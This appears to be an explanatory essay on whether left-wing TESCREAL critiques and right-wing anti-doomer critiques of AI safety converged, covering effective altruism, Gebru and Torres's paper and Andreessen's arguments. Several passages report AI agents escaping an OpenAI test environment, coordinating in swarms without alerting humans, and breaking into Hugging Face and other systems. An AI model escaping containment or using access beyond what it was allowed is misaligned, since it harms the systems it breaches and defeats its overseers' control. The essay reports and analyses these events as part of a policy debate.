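# Left-wing TESCREAL critiques and right-wing anti-doomer critiques of AI safety: did they converge?

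## The camps, the terms and the sequence of events

Since 2023, two groups of critics who oppose each other on most questions have both attacked people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. One group consists mainly of scholars who study discrimination, surveillance and other harms from AI systems already in use. They argue that talk of human extinction distracts from those harms and benefits the companies that sell the systems. The other group consists of technology investors and, since 2025, officials and allies of the Trump administration. They describe the warnings as the beliefs of a cult and a pretext for regulation. Because the two attacks sound alike in places, some observers have concluded that left and right converged on a common enemy, but others deny it.

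### Who the camps are

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms AI already causes. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, lists the camp's concerns as including biased facial recognition and hiring systems, the exploitation of workers, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and the power of a few technology companies. The camp's best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, which they treat as one bundle. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, is another prominent figure. The camp wants government to regulate systems already in use, hold companies answerable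 for biased decisions, limit surveillance and protect workers.

Catastrophic-risk advocates, whom opponents call "doomers", press for policies to guard against AI disasters on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on deep learning helped start the modern era of AI, is the most eminent of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. The advocates' demands on government range from outside inspection of AI companies to slower development to an international ban on systems more intelligent than humans.

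Texas Public Radio's guide divides this camp into "safetyists", who do the research and campaign in public, and effective altruists, who mostly supply the money. The two groups are hard to separate. The guide counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the effective altruists, whereas The Standard places him at the centre of rationalism, an online community that shares many members and ideas with effective altruism.

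Time also doesn't separate AI ethics from catastrophic-risk advocacy as neatly as the usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", suggest. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who sympathizes mostly with the safety side, proposed dropping the labels because forecasts of the decisive breakthrough had shrunk from decades to single-digit years, and an event that many experts expect within the decade is hardly long-term. On his account, the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. AI ethics deals with the risks of present technology, while AI safety deals with what happens once machines can rival humans for control.

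Accelerationists, who often call their creed "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), hold that developers should advance AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. They expect medical advances, higher living standards and relief from dangerous work. The tech right shares these hopes, also wants little government involvement, and seeks American dominance over China. Its members include David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who dismissed fears of extinction and mass unemployment as overblown in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman back Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against advocates of regulation.

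The populist right consists of conservatives who distrust the large AI companies and favour limits on them. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson have spoken about job losses, child safety, the technology industry's political power and threats to religious and traditional values. In September 2026 Bannon appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Both wanted tight restrictions on AI but disagreed about which ones. Sanders asked for an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon asked for slower development and a national regulator, and wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether.

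Some sceptics belong to none of these camps. "AI as Normal Technology", for instance, rejects both utopian and dystopian forecasts. A writer can doubt that AI will kill everyone without sharing the politics of Gebru or Andreessen.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. It starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up money to save a life abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. The Standard traces the organised movement to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which measures how much good charities do with their money. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which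 encourages people to give away at least a tenth of their income. Singer's *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* defends the movement by citing GiveWell's own figures, according to which donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, enough to save an estimated 340,000 lives.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known argument is that if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh almost any good done for the present generation. MacAskill and other philosophers in EA developed the view as worries about AI grew, and it became central to the movement, though many members still work on poverty or the treatment of farm animals.

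An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström divides the case that AI poses such a risk into two parts. First, people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and may do so fairly soon. Second, unless its makers align the machine's goals closely with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Anyone who accepts both parts has reason to worry about building ever more capable systems before solving the alignment problem. The argument does not require longtermism, since a person who cares only about people now alive can reach the same worry if the danger is near enough.

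The distinction matters because critics often attack EA as a way of attacking the warnings. The movement did pay for much of the early work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, financed it through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Many early staff and funders of Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also had EA ties. One early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor now serving 25 years for fraud. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies belonging to the movement, though his sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Karnofsky. Daniela told an interviewer in 2025 that she did not identify with the term either (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new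 front on Anthropic CEO*). Because the movement has no leader and no fixed doctrine, membership is much harder to document than close ties.

### Why "left" and "right" fit loosely

The labels "left-wing" and "right-wing" are convenient but only half accurate. Many AI ethics scholars write about error rates, training data and labour conditions rather than arguing as partisans, and they usually criticise companies. Gebru, for example, broke with Google, her employer, over a research paper. Many on the left share these scholars' concern about corporate power, but so does Bannon, who is closer to Gebru than to Sacks on that point.

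The American left has no single view of extinction warnings. Sanders repeats them, while a Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". That judgement probably owes more to the accelerationist case than to the ethics literature.

The right is divided even within the Trump administration. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were unhappy when Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on the banking system, although the administration publicly dismisses such worries about large-scale harm. Companies are divided too. Brockman helped found a super PAC against regulation,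 while his chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a slower pace.

### From the pause letter to the attack on effective altruism

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Complaints from AI ethicists surged after this letter and a second one that spring on extinction risk.

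Governments shifted their focus from AI safety to AI opportunity in early 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and in February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Texas Public Radio reported that swarms of agents worked together on the attack without alerting any human, and that they also hacked OpenAI. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incident gave catastrophic-risk advocates a documented case of many agents acting together outside their instructions, a kind of evidence they had mostly lacked in 2023.

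On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts. Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

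Coxon's testimony has limits. He had spent three years in the field but only four months at Anthropic, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was reporting fears that colleagues had told him privately and predicting how a race would affect careful work. He had a fair answer to the charge that such warnings inflate a company's value, since he had left before any of his shares vested.

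Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for safety research to keep up, and that the Hugging Face attack suggested how much damage a more capable swarm might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law hinders this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

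Amodei did not ask for a halt, and he wanted tighter chip export controls so that China could not overtake the United States in the meantime. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call the same day. The essay also acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy had already drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry or some of its firms shape the rules for their own benefit.

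The administration responded within three days. On 14 September Trump called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax", and by the next day the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

### What "converged" can mean

People who say the two critiques converged may mean one of three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. The examples below are invented.

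A parallel argument is a claim that both sides make. For example, a sociologist might write in a journal that an AI company's extinction warnings are really advertisements for its product, and a venture capitalist who has never heard of her might say the same on a podcast. Comparing the two texts is enough to establish a parallel argument, as long as they make the same claim, because both sides can use an insult such as "cult" for quite different complaints.

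Borrowing means that one side took the argument from the other. Suppose the venture capitalist's speechwriter reads the sociologist's article and uses her reasoning, without crediting her, in a speech against a bill to license AI developers. Resemblance alone can't prove borrowing, because both people might have drawn on the same newspaper story or thought of an obvious objection independently. Dates can rule borrowing out if the supposed borrower spoke first. Proving it requires a citation, an admission, an unusual shared phrase or a known go-between.

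Joint action means the two sides worked together. For example, the sociologist's institute and the venture capitalist's lobby might sign one letter against the licensing bill, or agree in advance who will approach which senator. They could do this while disagreeing about nearly everything, including why the bill is bad. The evidence would be signatures, meetings or shared money.

Political effect is separate from all three. Suppose the sociologist tells a committee that the licensing bill ignores discrimination, and a week later the venture capitalist tells it that the bill would give China the lead. They share no argument, have not read each other's work, and have never met. A wavering senator hears both objections, concludes that the bill has no support, and votes against it. The two critics have then helped defeat the bill without converging. They could also sign a joint letter that changes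 no votes. To show an effect, one has to argue that the senator would have voted otherwise if one of the critics had kept quiet, and public records are seldom enough to settle that.

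## The AI ethics case against existential-risk advocacy

Critics in AI ethics make four arguments against people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that the warnings distract from present harms, advertise the industry's products, follow an agenda set by a few rich donors, and come from an ideology with roots in eugenics. Writers often treat these as one argument, but each has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the other three.

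### Distraction from present harms

The distraction argument starts with harms AI already causes, such as those from biased hiring tools and facial recognition systems. Proponents say that attention, money and political will are limited, so resources devoted to a hypothetical machine can't help the people AI hurts now. They also consider the hypothetical danger too speculative to justify that sacrifice. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies the phrase "wishful worries" to imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the industry's loose term for a system that could match or surpass people at almost any intellectual task. On this account, talk of AGI's extreme futures diverts resources and helps concentrate control of the technology in a few hands.

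The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues that existential-risk advocacy leaves other questions neglected. If principles of justice and equity governed the conversation, he writes, people would pay more attention to "whom AI systems include and exclude". The passage appears on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google.

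The argument is strongest when it concerns companies' safety rules rather than how much press coverage each problem gets. Several AI companies have if-then safety policies, under which the company must add safeguards or stop if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, objects that harms to Black people are "architecturally absent" from this conditional logic. A hiring tool that turned away Black applicants would never trigger these policies, however many people it affected, because they set no threshold for that kind of harm.

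Researchers have since tested whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Even if it did, the critics' argument would still depend on their claim that the danger is remote, because attention to a large and near danger isn't a distraction. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan argues that people who think AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years worry more about AI, while people who don't think so worry more about climate change, and that their moral philosophy has little to do with the difference. This reply doesn't answer the objection about company thresholds, but that objection requires a smaller change, since a company could keep its rules on catastrophe and write others on discrimination.

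### Extinction as advertising

A company that warns that its product might end the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Investors and customers pay for powerful products, so according to the hype argument, AI companies profit from the fear and the public should discount the warnings.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends the suspicion to the idea of AGI itself. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes today's chatbots as brilliant marketing because the companies could present them as proof that big, unexpected advances were close. Its most telling evidence is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which reportedly defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, with no reference to intelligence. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the hype argument at book length in *The AI Con* (2025).

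A related charge is regulatory capture. Companies that already lead a field may welcome expensive safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), critics of the two open letters of 2023 accused notable signatories of trying to "moat out" their competitors for financial gain. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, called the letter on extinction risk "openly regulatory interference".

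However, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. It gives the public a reason to look for witnesses without that motive. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares before he spoke. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause on AI research, which would ruin the companies whose products he is supposedly advertising. *Measuring the Machine* records a 2022 survey of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the professional society for research on language technology, in which 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war. Although "plausibly" is a low bar and 327 people are a small part of the field, many of the respondents were academics who weren't selling chatbots.

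The warnings are also older than the products. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres writes that longtermists spent the past 20 years developing arguments for how a badly designed AGI could kill everyone. For most of that time, no company had anything resembling AGI to advertise. This creates some difficulty for anyone who holds both the hype argument, which treats the warnings as calculated, and the argument from ideology, which treats them as sincere. In Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, Zuckerman, who also uses the term TESCREAL, takes both doomers and accelerationists to be sincere. The two arguments can both be true only if they apply to different people, or to executives who believe the warnings and also profit from them.

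Some critics support the hype argument by saying that a language model only predicts words, so talk of it escaping or scheming is fantasy. The paper over which Gebru left Google gave this claim its best-known image, the "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without understanding them.

That description is accurate for how a model's training begins, but it is little help in predicting what the model can do once someone connects it to a computer and gives it a task. A program that predicts which command a skilled hacker would type next, and then runs that command, gets into the same servers as the hacker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got in, regardless of what they understood. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial that Hindustan Times republished, reports that on 28 September OpenAI scrapped the release of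 its latest model because it appeared too dangerous in testing. A cynic can read even that decision as advertising, though it meant giving up sales.

These events make it hard to argue that because AI only predicts words, it can't do serious harm on its own, though they don't show that AI will cause human extinction. The editorial adds that many recent incidents resemble scenarios effective altruists described on their blogs years ago, and that the movement has repeatedly and correctly predicted AI's rapid progress.

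### The power of a few donors

The critics' argument about donors would matter even if every warning were accurate. A few wealthy donors, most of whom made their money in technology, fund much of the research and lobbying on AI risk. People who depend on that money tend to share the donors' priorities. The public has to live with the results but had no say in them, so the critics regard the agenda as illegitimate.

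In The New Republic, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis names donors including Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who remain firmly in the effective altruist camp, and Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, who have publicly embraced and funded parts of the movement. In Gyauch-Lewis's view, effective altruism appeals to such men because it gives them moral permission to be rich, by treating a fortune as a step toward a better world. Bankman-Fried came close to admitting this after his business collapsed, when he told a journalist that his altruism had been a way to make the scramble for wealth and power look noble.

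Gyauch-Lewis also objects to the movement's arithmetic, using the example of a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners into work. A malaria net costs $2 to $5, and about 600 nets save one child's life. An effective altruist could therefore calculate that the same money would save as many as eight lives a week, and conclude that the jobs programme is immoral because children die for lack of that money. The result depends on what one counts. If cancer researchers weight every life equally, more money goes to the cancers of old age, but if they count the years that patients live after treatment, more goes to childhood cancers. Someone has to choose the weights, and Gyauch-Lewis thinks this predisposes effective altruists to defer to a chosen elite. When a billionaire chooses them for a whole field of research, the public cannot overturn the choice by voting.

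Other critics object to how money moves within the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) charges that a movement which promised to help distant strangers increasingly pays other effective altruists. For example, the EA fundraising body Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, a convicted fraudster and the former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, despite considerable uproar. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its IPO to send billions of dollars to the movement. Dario Amodei denies belonging to the movement. The forecast would come true only if existing shareholders, such as early staff and funders with EA ties, sold their shares and gave much of the money to EA causes.

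The worry also exists outside the left. In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao writes that he used to find the rationalist community harmless but now considers it "too big and consequential to safely ignore". Rao is a blogger who has known the community for nearly 20 years and has many friends in it.

Brennan replies that all social movements raise funds, advise governments and court good communicators. That is fair, but this defence suits a small pressure group better than a movement whose members, according to Hindustan Times, staff the world's leading AI companies. They helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. They probably sped up the AI race by adding competitors to it. This is a serious mark against their judgement, and the voters who now live with the consequences had no chance to prevent it.

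However, the donor argument supports less than its tone suggests. It supports public funding of safety research and disclosure of who pays for what, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe, because a forecast can be correct even if a rich person paid for it. Large fortunes, including those of Andreessen and Horowitz, also fund the campaign against AI regulation.

### What the TESCREAL paper argues

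Gebru and Torres set out the argument from ideology in "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", published in First Monday in April 2024. According to Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres, a philosopher, spent about a decade promoting longtermism before declaring in 2019 that its wide acceptance would be a catastrophe. Torres (2023) had already presented the acronym in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* as a practical solution for writers tired of listing seven long words.

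The paper examines why so many organisations want to build AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) says the paper draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres begin with eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first grew out of Francis Galton's work in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its followers wanted to improve the "human stock" over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second wave emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Its supporters leave the choice to individuals rather than the state, and deny any link with the earlier movement's prejudices. Gebru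 and Torres doubt this denial and treat the seven ideologies as the prime example of the second wave. The table takes its names and definitions from Globaia's digest of the paper.

| Ideology | Central belief | People and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and in the end "posthuman" | Julian Huxley; Nick Bostrom; World Transhumanist Association |
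| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More; Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass humans and change the world beyond comprehension | Ray Kurzweil; Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute |
| Cosmism | Posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI" |
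| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many who do so conclude that AI matters most | Yudkowsky; the website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill; Toby Ord; Open Philanthropy |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Bostrom; MacAskill; Hilary Greaves |

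Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share four properties, including a common ancestry and many of the same members. Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, and at least one of them appears in Globaia's digest under every ideology except cosmism.

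The seven ideologies also share a religious pattern of paradise and apocalypse. Their adherents believe that AGI will solve every problem if its makers align it with human values, and that the "default outcome" is doom if they don't. As *Whose Safety?* relates the argument, the prospect of apocalypse drives them to build AGI before somebody else does, rather than stay away from it.

The next shared property is prejudice, and the paper's targets resent this part most. According to Globaia, Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages from an Extropian mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. They note that Bostrom's influential 2002 paper listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among the existential risks. They also discuss a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism once tested. A former member of the movement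 said a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and that only those above 120 could earn them. The system gave people working on poverty or climate a low value and those working on AI the highest.

The last property is influence, by which Gebru and Torres mostly mean money. Jaiswal reports their list of current and former billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies or to the technological utopia they promise: Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Andreessen. Together these men have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. That total includes money for building AGI as well as for warning against it, so it doesn't show how much catastrophic-risk advocates have to spend.

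Andreessen's name on the list is important to any comparison with the right because it shows that accelerationists are among the paper's targets. The paper attacks the whole race to AGI, not only doomers. Andreessen embraced the label for a while and, as Torres records, described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". Torres acknowledges that longtermists want to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds AGI, while accelerationists call their fears unscientific and too pessimistic. But Torres concludes, in words that DAIR quotes, that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Both expect AGI to bring about a posthuman civilisation.

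### The objection that nobody can test AGI

The second half of the paper, on engineering, is more useful for policy than the first. Gebru and Torres argue in the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that undefined systems such as AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

An example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a company builds a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its engineers know what inputs the program will get and what it should output. They can collect thousands of X-rays, compare the program's answers with those of radiologists, and tell hospitals which patients it is likely to misdiagnose. Now suppose the company sells a program for any task. Its engineers have no list of uses to test and no standard that separates proper use from misuse. The goal of building AGI doesn't supply either one. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field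 guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which an engineer can't turn into a test plan.

Jaiswal sets out the further harms that Gebru and Torres trace to the race. Huge models use a great deal of energy and other resources, and their makers can't properly document or even understand the training data. These harms fall hardest on groups that are already marginalised. Describing AI systems as if they were people makes it easier for companies to avoid blame for what they did to workers and users. A company can also present its AGI programme as a safety project and win credit for protecting humanity from a danger it is helping to create. Gebru and Torres propose that researchers instead build "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety".

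A defender of general-purpose AI can answer that testers can look for particular dangers, such as skill at breaking into computers, without a complete list of uses. Such tests can reveal a danger, but they can't rule out dangers nobody thought to look for. The Hugging Face attack began with agents escaping a test environment, which tends to support Gebru and Torres. A stronger reply is that people want general systems because they have so many uses, and narrow systems would lose much of that benefit. This bears on whether the risk is worth taking, but it doesn't resolve the problem with testing.

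Many catastrophic-risk advocates would agree with the point. Yudkowsky thinks nobody currently knows how to build an AGI that wouldn't wipe out humanity. Gebru and Torres reach a similar conclusion about what companies shouldn't build, without relying on his scenario.

### Replies to the TESCREAL thesis

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, attacked the acronym from the left in their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that critics treat a complex set of philosophies as a single toxic thing promoted by a Silicon Valley elite, and that conspiracy theorists reason in the same way. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the philosophies' faults and uses technology to make people freer. Both repeated their objection in the 2025 Bungacast podcast episode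 *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, which lists "What is wrong with the acronym TESCREAL?" as its first question.

It is fairer to accuse Gebru and Torres of arguing from guilt by association than of alleging a conspiracy. They don't claim there is a secret plan, and the overlaps in membership and money are on the public record. Two Extropians later shaped the debate on AI risk, but that doesn't make every engineer who worries about it an Extropian, let alone a eugenicist. As Jaiswal notes, Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works towards AGI subscribes to the ideologies, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build it.

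Brennan concentrates on the differences within the bundle. Many effective altruists accept the arguments for worrying about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the stars. Yudkowsky would stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But Brennan also grants that the term is useful. The two men can disagree so sharply only because they agree on so much else: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is one of the technologies that will decide it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats would look just as similar to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections and free speech. A word for those shared assumptions would help the peasant, but it would mislead anyone who used it to predict what a particular Democrat wants.

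The claim of descent from eugenics could also be called a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. Galton, the founder of eugenics, also developed the statistics of correlation, which AI ethics researchers use to measure bias. The case for existential risk rests on two claims, one about what machines may soon be able to do and one about what goals they may have. Neither is about race, IQ or breeding, and Huxley's career has no bearing on whether they are true.

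History can still be useful evidence about people and institutions. If an organisation scored candidates by IQ and marked down those who worked on poverty, it is reasonable to ask whose interests it has in mind when it talks about benefiting humanity. The scoring system is better evidence on that question than the history of the British Eugenics Society, because it is recent and concerns people who still have influence. It supports a complaint about who makes the decisions, but doesn't show that their forecasts are wrong.

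Brennan goes too far in concluding, from Torres's calls to halt technological innovation and end economic growth, that the critique rests on "a complete rejection of technological progress". That may be a fair reading of some of Torres's essays, but it doesn't fit the paper Torres wrote with a computer scientist, which recommends building useful machines for specific purposes. Hughes and Sennesh wrote before the paper came out, and Brennan deals mostly with Torres's other writings, so neither reply answers the objection about testing.

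Brennan's stronger point is that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for backing a hypothetical treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, but Brennan doesn't see how Torres would enforce a moratorium without a similar threat. On whether to keep building AGI, then, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen.

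### Left and liberal critics in autumn 2026

When the Trump administration turned against effective altruism in September 2026, many writers on the left and in the centre declined to defend it. Rao published his criticism of the movement three days after Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and Torres called the movement "a dangerous cult" the next day. In The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis described a struggle between effective altruists and "the techno-fascist right", pointed out that the two groups overlap, and had little sympathy for either, but allowed that effective altruists with some humility about what they know often fund worthy projects.

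Faine Greenwood, who writes a newsletter on drones, makes a satirical version of the case in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026). Greenwood imagines a country that ignores the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays young graduates to study the risk that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones. These "Drone Safety Researchers" live in the same houses and go to the same parties as the drone companies' employees. Aviation experts lose their jobs, and drones keep falling on people outside the supermarket. The companies claim that the only way to save humanity from the dogs is for the companies to form a cartel overseen by their friends the researchers.

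The satire combines the arguments about distraction, hype and unaccountable insiders, and makes a serious point about priorities. Greenwood cites polls in which Americans worry about jobs, data centres and scams, and blames Trump's attacks on universities and non-profits for leaving the field to people with other concerns. But the comparison works only if the feared catastrophe is as absurd as a dog with thumbs, and AI agents had already broken into a real company two months before Greenwood published.

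Other critics of the movement no longer treat its strangeness as evidence about AI. The Economist editorial in Hindustan Times calls effective altruism "admirable, but dangerous" and objects that its calculations leave too little room for duties such as keeping promises or looking after family. But it accepts that effective altruists "have a point" about the risks to humanity. It also complains that their American opponents find it easier to attack the nerds than the argument.

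A columnist at Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, came to a similar position, though the columnist admits having no expertise in AI. The columnist regards the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism as a mixture of "absurd and nonsensical ideas" and is uneasy that so many people who warn about AI, including Coxon, come from that world. But the columnist also describes the leading companies' research as often reckless and warns that the philosophy's absurdity doesn't mean "AI is fine".

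## The accelerationist and tech-right case against AI safety advocacy

Eleven weeks after the pause letter, Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which still sets out most of the tech right's case. He starts from the finding that more intelligent people do better at nearly everything social scientists measure, including income, health and longevity. He argues that cheap machine intelligence would extend those gains to everyone by giving each child a tutor and each scientist a collaborator. He therefore considers building AI a moral obligation.

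He then considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. He uses an economic model of reform movements to explain why so many people believe the others.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The model takes its name from the prohibition of alcohol in the United States in the 1920s. Devout Christians, the "Baptists", campaigned for the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was destroying the country's morals. Bootleggers made fortunes because the ban closed their legal competitors. The Baptists gave the law a respectable justification, and the two groups didn't have to conspire or even meet for the bootleggers to benefit from it.

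In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who believe that AI threatens human existence. He thinks they are sincere: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". The bootleggers are chief executives whose companies would earn more if regulation kept competitors out. If Congress required a licence to train any large model, for example, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could hire the necessary lawyers and testers, but a start-up with ten employees or volunteers working on open-source software couldn't. The market leaders would become a government-protected cartel.

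Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters promised an end to banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. The banks' growth after the law doesn't prove that the law caused it, and he gives no other evidence.

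Andreessen writes that the Baptists-and-bootleggers model works "even when the Baptists are right", so it is a theory of legislation and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Someone who expects a catastrophe could accept all of it and conclude that lawmakers should write rules that small companies can afford to follow. To support his conclusion that AI needs no new rules, Andreessen also has to show that the danger is imaginary.

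His main argument for that is that AI can't want anything. He says animals evolved to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But AI doesn't need to be alive to do harm, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. He also complained that the advocates offered no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger was close. That complaint was fairer in 2023 than it is now, because AI companies have since adopted if-then policies that partly answer it by naming abilities that would count as warning signs.

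He also calls the advocates an apocalypse cult and matches them point by point to Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the expectation of a sudden transformation of the world. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), written by a software engineer, makes a more detailed case through a history of abusive experiments, race science and salvation stories among rationalists. Duncan thinks this history matters because the community's former members now ask the public to trust them on AI. Like the history of eugenics in the TESCREAL paper, it is relevant to whom to trust but doesn't show whether the forecasts are right.

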